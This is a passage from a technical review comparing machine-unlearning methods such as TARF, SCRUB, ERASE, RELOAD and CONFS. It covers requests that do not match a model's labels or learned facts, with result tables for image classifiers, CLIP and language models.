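Tuning matters most for gradient ascent. When the target forget accuracy is zero, running too long does no harm on this metric, but under model mismatch the same run pushes forget accuracy far below the target. A gentler run could have ended much closer to it, although it would still have damaged the sibling classes. Gradient ascent therefore ranks last partly because its stopping point suits a different request.

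Tuning every method to get the lowest Gap would not be fair either, because calculating the Gap requires the retrained reference, which an engineer with a real request doesn't have. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, avoid this by tuning on held-out pictures. For each method they try a grid of settings and keep the one with the lowest

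(1 − λ) · (goal score) + λ · (rise in error on held-out pictures)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model's general accuracy counts. If the model becomes more accurate, the second term is zero, so a method can't make up for poor unlearning by improving the classifier. The goal score depends on the purpose of the request. For privacy, it is the difference between the average loss on the forget data and the average loss on held-out pictures with the same labels. For removing a harmful bias, it is minus the error on the forget data, so the more pictures the model gets wrong, the better.

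They applied this to SCRUB, L1-sparse unlearning, SalUn, random labelling and NegGrad+ on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, using networks of different widths. Unlearning generally worked best in wide networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. These networks could change their predictions close to the forget images while leaving most others unchanged.

Narrow networks sometimes seemed to do well on privacy for a different reason. They had memorised so little that their forget data was already hard to recognise before unlearning, so the methods had little to remove. Without the original model's score, this would look like successful unlearning.

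The ranking also depended on the purpose of the request. L1-sparse unlearning, the only one of the five methods that never uses the forget data, could work for privacy, but removing a bias required a method that uses that data. For "boy" and "girl", L1-sparse unlearning ranks near the top if the model should match the reference, and near the bottom if it should stop recognising boys and girls.

These experiments used requests to unlearn 1,000 examples under the model's own labels. To tune for privacy under model mismatch, an engineer would need held-out pictures of boys and girls, because pictures of people in general would give the wrong target if the model is more or less accurate on boys than on men.

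There is little evidence on how model size affects unlearning under mismatch. Zhu and colleagues tested VGG-19, ResNet-18 and WideResNet. Fine-tuning's Gap rose slightly across the three, in that order, while TARF's fell from 4.87 to 2.89 to 2.11. The networks also differ in design, so size may not be the cause.

### Do other groups find the same order?

The studies by Gao and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues both include five of the same methods, the same network and the same datasets, so we can check whether two groups get the same ranking for ordinary class removal. The table gives the distance from each study's own reference, in points, averaged over accuracy on test pictures from the forgotten class and from the retained classes.

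| | CIFAR-10, Gao | CIFAR-10, Zheng | CIFAR-100, Gao | CIFAR-100, Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24.08 | 0.87 | 27.57 | 4.21 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.95 | 5.80 | 3.06 | 1.34 |
| SCRUB | 1.69 | 0.01 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Random labelling | 0.91 | 0.05 | 1.84 | 0.64 |
| SalUn | 0.78 | 0.07 | 1.53 | 0.93 |

The rankings agree only loosely. The rank correlation between the two groups is 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, and many of the differences between methods are a point or less. Random labelling and SalUn are next to each other in all four rankings, which is expected if SalUn's mask has little effect.

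Fine-tuning's results vary most. After the removal of a single CIFAR-100 class, the fine-tuned model still classified 53.20% of the class's pictures correctly in Gao and colleagues' experiments and 3.00% in Zheng and colleagues'. Fine-tuning comes last in both CIFAR-100 rankings, yet it had the lowest Gap of seven methods when Zhu and colleagues removed "boy" and "girl" from a model with separate labels for them. The settings probably explain much of this variation, although the groups may also have removed different classes. Fine-tuning's high rank under model mismatch is less sensitive to the settings, because even a run that forgets too little ends up fairly close to the reference in that case.

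Neither group included plain gradient ascent, boundary shifting or influence unlearning. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny covers a wider range of methods, with ten existing ones including fine-tuning, gradient ascent, L1-sparse unlearning, boundary shifting, SalUn and SCRUB. He also adds a stronger membership test, U-LiRA, as does *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark for image classifiers.

The usual membership test applies one cut-off to every picture, so it can misclassify an easy picture as a training picture. For each picture, U-LiRA instead compares the outputs of many models that trained on it and then unlearned it with those of many models that never saw it. If an attacker can tell the two sets of outputs apart, the unlearning has left a trace. Unusually low confidence is as much a trace as unusually high confidence, so wrong labels don't count as thorough forgetting.

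This test takes a lot of computation. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) explains that the full procedure would repeat the unlearning and retraining many times for every picture, so researchers reuse a shared pool of models. The original version used 256 models and removed 20 pictures at a time, all from the same class. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) also trains 256 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, but removes 200 pictures at a time. It uses 128 of the models to learn what the outputs look like and the other 128 to measure how often the attack succeeds. To apply the test to "boy" and "girl" under model mismatch, researchers would have to train a similar pool of superclass models, some with those pictures and some without.

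## Which methods are built to cope with mismatch, and do they?

Fine-tuning and gradient ascent don't account for what the requester wants removed, so each works well only when the request happens to suit it. Four newer methods are designed to handle requests that don't fit the labels or that cover only part of the unwanted data.

Zhu and colleagues designed TARF ("target-aware forgetting") for all four of their cases. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* introduces a two-phase method for removing one class from a superclass model. ERASE, by Chakrabarti and Baranwal, has the same purpose but changes the pictures instead of the model. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Cooper and colleagues (2026) developed RELOAD so that a company could delete the forget data before unlearning starts. They also tested it on requests that identify only some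 of the unwanted data.

| | Goal | What it needs | Mismatch it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARF | Match the retrained reference | Forget data, all other training data, which case applies, how many classes are missing | All of them |
| Two-phase method | Make the model fail on the forget data | Forget data, siblings, other retained data | Model mismatch |
| ERASE | Make the model fail on the forget data | Training pictures with subclass labels | Model mismatch |
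| RELOAD | Match the retrained reference | Retained data, a gradient saved at the end of training | Incomplete forget data |

None of the main comparisons for the other three methods includes TARF, so there is no direct test of which copes best.

### How TARF works

TARF minimises

L(t) = − k(t) · (average loss on the forget data) + (average of τ · loss over all other training data)

The first part is gradient ascent and the second is ordinary training. The strength of the ascent, k(t), changes with time t, measured in epochs. The filter τ is 1 for a picture that the model should go on training on and 0 for one that it should skip. They follow these schedules:

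k(t) = k · (T − t − t₀) / T

τ = 1 if t ≥ t₁ and the loss on the picture changed by less than β during the first t₁ epochs; otherwise τ = 0

T is the length of the run, ten epochs in these experiments. With k at 0.5 and t₀ at 2, the strength starts at 0.4, halves by epoch 4 and reaches zero at epoch 8. After that the formula gives a negative strength, which would train the model on the forget data again. Zhu and colleagues describe the end of the run as training on the retained data only, so presumably the ascent stops there.

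The run has three phases:

1. **Identify.** For the first epoch the model does only gradient ascent on the forget data. Pictures with similar features lose accuracy too (the "representation gravity" described earlier), so the classes whose accuracy falls most probably belong to the target concept. The filter removes them from the training data.
2. **Separate.** The ascent continues, more and more weakly, while the model trains on the pictures that passed the filter.
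3. **Approximate retraining.** The ascent ends and the model goes on training on those pictures, as in fine-tuning.

Target mismatch shows why TARF's filter could work. Gradient ascent on boys and girls also lowers the 100-label model's accuracy on babies, men and women, but leaves it near 97% on everything outside "people". TARF uses this contrast to find the three missing classes. Dropping them leaves no people in the training data, so the request becomes ordinary class removal. Forget accuracy over all five classes was 0.29% at the end.

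Under model mismatch the filter would do harm, because gradient ascent again affects the pictures of babies, men and women most, but here the model has to keep them. Zhu and colleagues treat all the remaining data as retained in this case, so the filter has nothing to remove. The resulting method is close to NegGrad+, except that the ascent starts first and its weight decreases over time.

### TARF's results

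The table compares TARF's Gap with the best result among the seven older methods ranked earlier, and with the newer figures for SCRUB.

| | All matched | Model mismatch | Target mismatch | Data mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, TARF | 1.21 | 2.37 | 0.38 | 1.61 |
| CIFAR-100, best of seven | 1.49 | 6.34 | 8.95 | 2.75 |
| CIFAR-100, SCRUB (2026) | 0.71 | 2.45 | 29.90 | 45.54 |
| CIFAR-10, TARF | 0.97 | 2.45 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
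| CIFAR-10, best of seven | 1.54 | 4.14 | 21.23 | 6.56 |
| CIFAR-10, SCRUB (2026) | 1.03 | 3.61 | 25.53 | 46.76 |

TARF beats the seven older methods in every column and takes about as long as fine-tuning. Its lead is largest under target mismatch, where none of the others has a step for finding the missing classes.

Under model mismatch on CIFAR-100, TARF removes about three quarters of the unchanged model's estimated Gap, while fine-tuning removes about a third. Most of the difference comes from the membership score, where TARF is 3 points from the reference and fine-tuning is 14. Their average accuracy errors are closer, at 2.1 points for TARF and 3.7 for fine-tuning.

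SCRUB's newer figure of 2.45 is practically the same as TARF's 2.37. The mean and spread that Zhu and colleagues report for TARF imply two runs, with Gaps of about 1.2 and 3.5, so a difference of 0.08 is too small to be meaningful. SCRUB, an existing method, may therefore handle model mismatch about as well as TARF, which was designed for it, at least on CIFAR-100.

The preprint doesn't report how well TARF's model still recognises babies, men and women. We can't calculate this as we did for the older methods, because TARF produces different models for model mismatch and data mismatch. But its forget accuracy of 84.78% on boys and girls suggests that the model still labels babies, men and women as "people" too.

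TARF also did well on six less complete requests, with Gaps between 0.43 and 2.31. In one, the requester wanted boys and girls removed from a superclass model but supplied only one of the two classes. TARF's Gap on that request was 1.11, compared with 3.72 for fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues varied several parts of the method:

- In the all-matched case on CIFAR-100, a starting strength k of about 0.05 worked well, and larger values damaged the retained data.
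- On two model-mismatch requests, ascent that faded brought forget accuracy closer to the reference than ascent that stayed constant or grew.
- Under target mismatch, they compared dropping the newly found classes with running ascent on them as well. Both made the model forget, but dropping them did less harm to retain accuracy.

### How fair is the comparison?

TARF gets information that the other methods don't. It trains on images of babies, men and women under model mismatch and skips them under data mismatch. The original model and the forget data are the same in both cases, so TARF must have been given the type of request as well. Each older method has to use one model for both requests, and no single model could score well on both.

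For target mismatch, Zhu and colleagues also assume that the number of missing classes is known. The filter can then rank the classes by how much accuracy they lost and drop the top three. Without that number, the engineer would have to decide how many of the top-ranked classes belong to the target concept.

The ascent strength also differs between cases. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.04 for model mismatch and 0.02 otherwise, and on CIFAR-100 the difference was tenfold. Anyone trying to reproduce the results will find that the preprint's appendices give conflicting values for t₀ and t₁ under target and data mismatch. One gives 1 and 2, and the other gives 2 and 1.

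A fairer test would give fine-tuning the same filtered training data. Under data mismatch, fine-tuning would then use no pictures labelled "people". This is ordinary class removal, where its Gap is already low, so it might do nearly as well as TARF. Zhu and colleagues didn't run this test, so we can't tell how much of TARF's lead under target and data mismatch comes from the filter and how much from the rest of the method. Under model mismatch the filter plays no part, and the natural comparison would be NegGrad+ with its weight tuned for that request. It isn't among the eight methods they compared.

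The filter doesn't always find the right classes, either. Zhu and colleagues ran ascent on two classes from each CIFAR-100 superclass and listed the ten classes that lost the most accuracy. For some superclasses, the list omitted members of the target concept. They cite "aquatic mammals" and "fish" as superclasses that are hard to tell apart by appearance. If a requester wanted all aquatic mammals removed and marked only dolphins and whales, the filter might wrongly select sharks for removal and miss beavers.

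### Forgetting first and repairing the siblings afterwards

The two-phase method in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* divides the retained data into siblings and unrelated classes. Under model mismatch this needs no extra labelling, because the siblings are the retained pictures with the same superclass label as the forget data.

Phase one raises the loss on the forget data while holding the loss on the unrelated classes at its original value. It does this with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool for optimising one quantity while keeping another fixed. Write v for how far the loss on the unrelated classes has drifted from its starting value. The method minimises

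− (average loss on the forget data) + λ · v + ½ · μ · v²

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the drift is penalized. It starts at zero and changes by μ · v after every step, so the penalty keeps increasing for as long as the model does worse on the unrelated classes than before. In NegGrad+ an engineer has to choose a fixed balance in advance, whereas this method adjusts the balance as it runs. The method also caps the loss on each forget picture, at 10 for CIFAR-100, and stops applying ascent to a picture once its loss reaches the cap. Plain gradient ascent has no such stopping point.

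By design, phase one does nothing to protect the sibling classes, so the model forgets them too. When the request was to remove aquarium fish from a CIFAR-100 superclass model, accuracy after this phase fell to 0.00% on aquarium fish and 0.10% on the four other kinds of fish, while it stayed at 100% on the unrelated classes.

Phase two retrains the model on the siblings. Each update starts from the gradient that would lower the loss on them. Gradient projection then subtracts any part that lies along the gradients of the forget loss and the unrelated loss, so a small step changes neither loss. As described earlier, this holds the average forget loss steady but still lets the model relearn the aquarium fish that look most like their siblings.

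To prevent that, the method also tracks how the losses are spread out. It uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one collection of numbers is from another. For two lists of losses of equal length, sort each from lowest to highest, giving a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, and calculate

W₂ = √( average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

Suppose three forget pictures each have a loss of 5 after phase one, and later have losses of 0.1, 5 and 9.9. The average is still 5, but the model now recognises the first picture with a confidence of 0.9. W₂ has gone from 0 to 4, so it picks up the change that the average hides. Phase two therefore replaces the forget loss in the projection with

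(1 − α) · (average forget loss) + α · W₂²

where W₂ compares the current losses with those at the end of phase one, and α is 0.5.

This limits how much the model can relearn. With 20 labels, a correct prediction needs a confidence of at least 1/20, which means a loss of at most about 3. If every forget picture had a loss of 10 after phase one, and phase two kept the combined quantity exactly constant, the formula would limit forget accuracy to 1/(10 − 3)², or about 2%. The projection is exact only for very small steps, so the real limit is looser.

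### What the two-phase method achieves

The table gives training accuracy, in percent, for the aquarium fish request with ResNet-18. The last column is the absolute difference between each method's forget accuracy and the retrained model's. SSD is selective synaptic dampening, DELETE is the method from *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, and Munba and GDR are recent methods for handling conflicts between forgetting and retaining.

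| | Forget data | Siblings | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 38.40 | 99.98 | 0.00 |
| Two-phase method | 0.00 | 98.17 | 38.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.67 | 99.47 | 38.27 |
| L1-sparse | 55.93 | 98.48 | 17.53 |
| Munba | 33.80 | 92.17 | 4.60 |
| SSD | 37.40 | 43.75 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 4.47 | 58.65 | 33.93 |
| SalUn | 3.20 | 52.27 | 35.20 |
| GDR | 4.87 | 31.92 | 33.53 |
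| DELETE | 0.00 | 3.57 | 38.40 |

If the goal is to make the model fail only on aquarium fish, the two-phase method is clearly the best, because no other method combines a forget accuracy near zero with a sibling accuracy above 60%. If the goal is to match retraining, Munba comes closest overall, and the two-phase method is as far below the reference as fine-tuning is above it. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* states that its goal is suppression, for requests such as removing offensive content. The method shouldn't be used for a privacy request without changing that goal.

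The results were similar for dogs in a Vision Transformer that labelled them "mammals". After unlearning, accuracy was 0.00% on dogs and 98.95% on the other mammals, while a retrained model still classified 62.82% of the dogs correctly. Unlearning was less successful on the celebrity portraits, where forget accuracy on test pictures fell from 81.37% to 25.48% and accuracy on the rest of the same class fell from 89.93% to 75.05%.

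In one experiment the two goals coincide. The researchers trained a text classifier to tell toxic sentences from normal ones, but labelled every toxic sentence about LGBTQ people "normal". The request was to forget those mislabelled sentences, with normal sentences about the same people as the siblings. A model retrained without the mislabelled sentences reproduces the wrong label on only 8.58% of them, because the rest of the training data doesn't contain this error. The two-phase method reduced that rate from 85.06% to 11.95% and kept 88.88% accuracy on the siblings. SalUn reached 13.66% but kept only 60.80% accuracy on the siblings.

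The researchers also tested phase one alone, with the siblings included in its constraint. Judging by their description (the row labels in their table seem to be swapped), forget accuracy was then 7.13% and sibling accuracy 98.30% on the training data, close to the full method's 0.00% and 98.17%. On test pictures, sibling accuracy was 72.75%, compared with 78.17% for the full method, but accuracy on the unrelated classes was about three points higher. So a self-adjusting penalty that protects the siblings achieves most of the full method's effect without phase two.

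SCRUB also did better against the two-phase method with a Vision Transformer than with ResNet-18. On the aquarium fish request, the Vision Transformer with SCRUB reached 1.93% on the forget data and 99.98% on the siblings, against 0.00% and 98.50% with the two-phase method. The large gap between the methods with ResNet-18 may be partly due to SCRUB's sensitivity to its settings.

The method tolerates some error in the division of the retained data. When the researchers wrongly put a fifth of the siblings among the unrelated classes, forget accuracy stayed at zero and sibling accuracy dropped to 93.93%. They also tried selecting siblings automatically, taking the tenth of the retained pictures that appeared most often among the 20 nearest neighbours of the forget pictures. They reported comparable results. Automatic selection could help when the pictures at risk don't share a label with the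 forget data. The whole procedure took 14.2 minutes, compared with 12.4 for fine-tuning and 70.1 for retraining.

### ERASE: changing the picture instead of the model

ERASE leaves the weights alone and disturbs the model's input. Before any request arrives, an engineer calculates a pattern for every subclass. For each training picture, they find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and then average these signs over the subclass. When a request comes in, they combine the patterns:

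p = ε_f · (pattern for the forget subclass) − ε_r · (average pattern for its siblings)

Training adjusts only the two strengths, ε_f and ε_r, to raise the loss on the forget subclass and lower it on the siblings. In use, the model first labels the original picture. If that label is the affected superclass, ERASE adds p, scaled to the picture's overall pixel strength, and the model labels the picture again.

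Chakrabarti and Baranwal compared ERASE with five other methods on superclass models. The table gives some of their test accuracies, in percent. "Ascent and descent" means gradient ascent on the forget data combined with training on the retained data.

| | Forget, CIFAR-100 | Siblings, CIFAR-100 | All retained, CIFAR-100 | Forget, TinyImageNet | Siblings, TinyImageNet | All retained, TinyImageNet |
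|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.83 | 82.83 | 82.83 | 83.47 | 83.47 | 83.47 |
| Ascent and descent | 25.76 | 78.61 | 81.24 | 10.52 | 65.40 | 67.45 |
| Boundary Unlearning | 9.85 | 26.61 | 60.69 | 4.59 | 40.45 | 57.73 |
| ERASE | 28.53 | 76.01 | 81.73 | 14.64 | 68.80 | 82.76 |

On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, ERASE forgot slightly less than ascent and descent and harmed the siblings slightly more. Its advantage is that it hardly affects the unrelated classes, because it alters only pictures that the model assigns to the affected superclass. This advantage mattered much more on TinyImageNet, where the retained classes lost 16 points under ascent and descent.

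ERASE worked poorly on recordings from wearable sensors, where the superclass was an activity such as walking and the subclass was one person doing it. Accuracy on the person to be forgotten fell only from 97% to 76%. One person's walking resembles another's, so the two patterns probably point in similar directions. Subtracting one from the other would then leave little that affects only the person to be forgotten.

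The results include no retrained reference, so they can't show whether ERASE behaves like a model that never had the data. The information also stays in the weights, where anyone with access to them could look for it. Chakrabarti and Baranwal also point out that images from the affected superclass go through the model twice, so an attacker could detect them by timing the answers unless the operator makes every answer take equally long.

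### RELOAD: unlearning without the forget data

Most unlearning methods need the forget data, so a company has to keep the records that someone has asked it to delete. RELOAD avoids this by saving the gradient of the total training loss when training ends. Because that loss is a sum over examples, the company can delete the forget data and still recover its gradient by subtracting the gradient on the retained data from the saved one. RELOAD then takes one step of gradient ascent, reinitializes selected weights, and fine-tunes the model on the retained data until the loss converges.

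To select the weights, RELOAD calculates a "knowledge value" for each:

(size of the forget gradient + ε) / (size of the total gradient + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It resets the weights with the lowest values, on the reasoning that a small forget gradient means the weight already fits the forget data well. SalUn's mask follows nearly the opposite rule and selects the weights with the largest forget gradients. Both methods report good results, which fits the finding by Habbati and colleagues that a random mask worked as well as SalUn's.

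When a random tenth of the data was removed from CIFAR-100 with its ordinary labels, RELOAD's forget accuracy was within 0.30 points of the reference, while SalUn's was 13.14 points away. When 100 images from one class were removed, the difference was 3.44 points for RELOAD and 10.72 for Fisher-noise scrubbing, the next-best method in the paper's main table.

In the experiment relevant to mismatch, Newatia and colleagues poisoned the training data by altering 100 CIFAR-10 pictures to corrupt the model, then identified only some of them to each unlearning method. Even with just 10 identified, RELOAD restored high accuracy on the affected pictures, while the other methods often did poorly. On CIFAR-100, a method called Bad Teacher did better but needed much more computation.

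As in target and data mismatch, the forget data in this request is incomplete, but RELOAD doesn't search for the missing pictures. It counts the other 90 poisoned pictures as retained data, so they stay in the fine-tuning set. It may succeed because tens of thousands of clean pictures outweigh them. If someone wanted all people removed from a superclass model but marked only the boys and girls, 1,500 correctly labelled pictures of babies, men and women would remain, and fine-tuning would teach the model to recognise people again.

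## Does the same problem appear in image-text and language models?

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, so an engineer can check whether a request matches it. Many newer models have no such list. CLIP, an image-text model, turns a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. To classify a picture, a user supplies some names and picks the one most similar to the picture. The user can switch from "monkey" and "dog" to "marmoset" and "howler monkey" without changing the model. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) and has no class labels.

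The mismatch remains because unlearning still needs examples. An engineer has to pair pictures with words, or write out questions and answers. These examples may be narrower or broader than what the model learned, or worded differently. The requester usually can't help choose them. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) points out that someone who wants a language model to stop reproducing a song doesn't know which documents, quotations or near-copies the model learned the words from. Its benchmark therefore starts from a list of 50 works and also scores the step that turns the list into forget data.

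### Marmosets and other monkeys

*Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* comes closest to model mismatch. The researchers tried to make the model forget marmosets, one of four kinds of monkey in an ImageNet superclass, and box turtles, one of four kinds of turtle in another. For the existing methods, each picture was paired with the name of its superclass, such as "monkey" for a marmoset. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smaller of two image networks. "Ascent and descent" uses the other kinds as its retained data.

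| | Marmosets | Other monkeys | All ImageNet | Box turtles | Other turtles | All ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.0 | 54.7 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 70.3 | 59.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.5 | 87.1 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 72.1 | 26.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.9 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 42.1 |
| Ascent and descent | 0.0 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 0.1 | 57.2 | 28.1 |
| Three-stage method | 0.0 | 50.2 | 54.5 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 50.6 |

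Gradient ascent on marmosets also destroyed the model's ability to recognize other monkeys, much as it did for babies, men and women in the CIFAR-100 superclass model. With the larger network, accuracy on the other monkeys fell from 52.6% to 0.3%, and on the other turtles from 77.1% to 22.1%. Three other methods, Fisher noise and two that smooth the model's response to noisy copies of a picture, did even more damage.

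Fine-tuning protected the siblings but damaged almost everything else. For example, accuracy on pictures of food fell from 60.9% to 17.4%. Nobody outside the original developers has CLIP's training data, so the "retained data" here were only pictures of other monkeys. A model that trains on those alone loses other abilities.

Fine-tuning also made the model forget marmosets. This is odd, because training on other pictures named "monkey" should help it keep that name for marmosets. The test may have used narrower names than "monkey", in which case training on howler monkeys could have made the model less likely to match marmosets with their own name, as happens when classes have separate labels.

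The three-stage method comes from the same paper. It first finds the layers that matter more for marmosets than for other monkeys, and trains those to lower the similarity between marmosets and the word "monkey". It then trains on the other monkeys to repair the damage, and finally averages the new weights with the original ones. The averaging needs care. In a test on airplanes, a mix with about 65% of the original weights had a forget accuracy of 8.8%, but at 90% it was back up to 68.8%, almost where it started. (The paper's formula has the two shares the other way round, but its results fit only this reading.)

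In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the model forget sketches of cars while keeping cars in two other drawing styles. The last column shows their overall score, which averages how much of the target the model forgot and how much accuracy it kept on six other tests.

| | Sketched cars | Cars in other styles | All ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.1 | 82.5 | 58.6 | |
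| Fine-tuning | 99.5 | 98.3 | 1.1 | 20.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.0 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 83.2 |
| Ascent and descent | 14.5 | 70.2 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
| Three-stage method | 2.1 | 66.0 | 51.9 | 87.2 |

Among the six older methods, gradient ascent rises from third place for marmosets to first for sketched cars, while fine-tuning falls from second place to last. Fine-tuning even made the model better at recognising sketched cars, because it trained the model to link the same word to cars in the other styles. The model's overall ImageNet accuracy fell to 1.1%, probably because every training picture showed a car and the model learned to answer "car" for everything.

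The ranking of the methods depends on the request, but these two requests differ in more than their level of detail. For the sketch request, the researchers first fine-tuned CLIP on the drawn styles, which may have made that knowledge easier to remove.

### Breeds, groups of breeds and car models

*Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* varies more directly how specific the request is. Its dog pictures cover 99 breeds in 14 groups. In the fine request, a larger CLIP model must forget ten breeds, such as the golden retriever, but still recognise those dogs as members of their groups. In the coarse request, it must forget whole groups, such as retrievers and setters, along with all their breeds. Another fine request covers nine car models.

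The methods had no retained pictures to train on, so several use the forget pictures a second time to protect other knowledge. One trains the model on each picture with its group name while using gradient ascent to unlearn its breed. Others add an anchor, which penalizes changes in how the model rates the picture against the groups and the remaining breeds.

The score combines quality Q, the share of accuracy on the target that the model lost, with utility U, the average share of accuracy it kept elsewhere:

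score = 2 · Q · U / (Q + U)

| | Ten breeds | Groups of breeds | Nine car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded ascent with anchor | 95.20 | 90.81 | 93.84 |
| NPO with anchor | 92.24 | 87.82 | 82.63 |
| Ascent with anchor | 84.68 | 82.32 | 55.98 |
| Ascent with group name | 73.58 | 47.46 | 82.86 |
| Task vector | 73.13 | 86.60 | 77.94 |
| SalUn | 62.43 | 83.94 | 71.89 |
| Maximum entropy with group name | 57.52 | 73.91 | 76.20 |
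| Random labelling | 56.30 | 75.63 | 70.24 |
| Gradient ascent | 11.85 | 47.62 | 4.09 |

Bounded ascent, the paper's own method, stops lowering the correct breed's score once it trails another breed's by a set margin. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a loss from work on language models. Its effect weakens once the model gives the correct answer a much lower probability than the original model did. A task vector is the change in weights from training on the forget data. The engineer subtracts it from the original model's weights. Maximum entropy trains the model towards equal probabilities for all breeds.

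Plain ascent on the ten breeds lowered accuracy on their groups from 86.2% to 1.0%, and on all other breeds from 65.6% to 1.6%. With the group name added, accuracy was 69.6% on the groups but only 9.3% on the other breeds. The method with the group name drops from fourth place to last in the coarse request, probably because the group name is then something to forget and can no longer serve as protection.

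The rank correlation is 0.65 between the two dog requests and 0.70 between the dog breeds and the car models, which are requests at the same level. Changing the subject therefore changes the ranking of the methods about as much as changing the level does, so this study is only weak evidence that the level matters.

Changing the photographs had a larger effect. When the researchers tested four of the models on another collection of pet photographs, the two leading methods fell to the bottom of the ranking. After bounded ascent, the model still recognised 72.1% of the breeds it was meant to forget. Its forgetting was partly tied to the photographs it trained on, although the second collection also has fewer breeds to choose between, which makes the test easier. Bounded ascent also worked better with more photographs, removing 70% of the accuracy on the target with ten per breed and 93% with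 thirty.

### Requests with too few facts or too many

For a language model, the forget data are usually passages or questions with answers, and the loss is the cross-entropy summed over the answer's tokens. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the forget data don't match what the model has memorised. It used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, to control exactly what the model had learned.

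For each of 20 authors, they chose five facts that the model had learned and the requester listed, five that the model had learned but the requester left out, and five that the requester listed but the model had never seen. The model had also learned about the other 180 authors. The table shows the probability the model gave to the correct answers after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

| | Learned and requested | Learned, not requested | Other authors |
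|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Learned facts only in the request | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Unseen facts added to the request | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

When the request covered only some of the facts about the 20 authors, unlearning weakened the omitted facts hardly more than facts about unrelated people. With images, by contrast, gradient ascent on boys and girls also removed the other people. Two facts about the same author, such as a birthplace and a prize, don't seem to be linked in this way, so ascent can't make up for an incomplete request.

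Adding the unseen facts brought almost no extra forgetting and did much more damage to the model's knowledge of the other authors. Kim and colleagues found that the gradients of the unseen facts overlapped far more with those of the retained data. Gradient ascent also makes the largest updates where the model's confidence is already low, which is presumably the case for facts it never learned. Zhu and colleagues had set aside requests that include too much as impractical. Such requests are likely with a language model, because people can list their own details but can't see which ones the model has learned.

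*Confess What You Know* addresses this problem by building the forget data from the model's own answers. Its method, CONFS, prompts the model several times for information about a person. A second model splits the answers into individual facts, and CONFS then prompts the first model for further details, such as the year of a book it mentioned. CONFS turns the facts into questions and keeps those that the first model answers consistently. The process takes about four minutes per person.

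Kim and colleagues compared the result with the original training data and with forget data generated in two other ways. One asks the model for questions and answers from memory. The other follows *RWKU* (2024), a benchmark about 200 famous people, and prompts the model for longer text. They applied four losses to each set: gradient ascent, gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, NPO, and rejection tuning, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know.

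The table shows the average probability of correct answers about other authors minus the same average for the target authors, calculated from the reported results. The difference is about zero before unlearning, and higher is better.

| | Original data | CONFS | *RWKU* prompts | Free recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent with retained data | 0.395 | 0.260 | 0.135 | 0.043 |
| NPO | 0.035 | 0.238 | −0.054 | −0.108 |
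| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.249 | −0.017 | −0.013 |
| Rejection tuning | 0.019 | 0.107 | −0.010 | 0.012 |

The loss that uses retained data ranks first throughout. NPO falls from second to last with the two poorer sets, although the differences among the lower three methods are mostly small. With free recall, 91% of the facts were not in the original data, compared with 54% for CONFS, so most of the targets were wrong for every method.

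Three of the four losses separate the target authors from other authors better with CONFS than with the original data, which the paper calls the gold standard. However, that standard is a set of forget data rather than a model retrained without the target authors. Gradient ascent with the original data lowered the probability of correct answers about other authors from 0.989 to 0.331, a drop that retraining would not cause.

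CONFS made much less difference on real people. For the ten people tested, the share of the correct answer that the model reproduced was 0.060 after gradient ascent with CONFS and 0.065 with the benchmark's own forget data. With NPO, it was 0.080 with either dataset. Only rejection tuning improved noticeably with CONFS, from 0.525 to 0.368. The original model scored 0.521.

### The same fact in another form

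Even when the forget data lists every fact to be removed, unlearning may fail if the question format changes. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) introduces the ORT benchmark, which tests knowledge of 200 famous people in four formats: simple questions, sentences with a blank, multiple choice, and questions that the model must answer letter by letter. The last two require tokens that the forget data didn't contain. For instance, if training has lowered the probability of "1947" as Stephen King's birth year, the model may still choose option A when A stands for 1947.

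The table gives results for Llama 3. The first number in each cell is the percentage by which the probability of correct answers about the target fell, and the second is the same figure for people the model should remember. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer.

| | Simple question | Blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
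| Gradient ascent | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
| NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |
| Rejection tuning | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
| DPO | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 | 12 / 6 |

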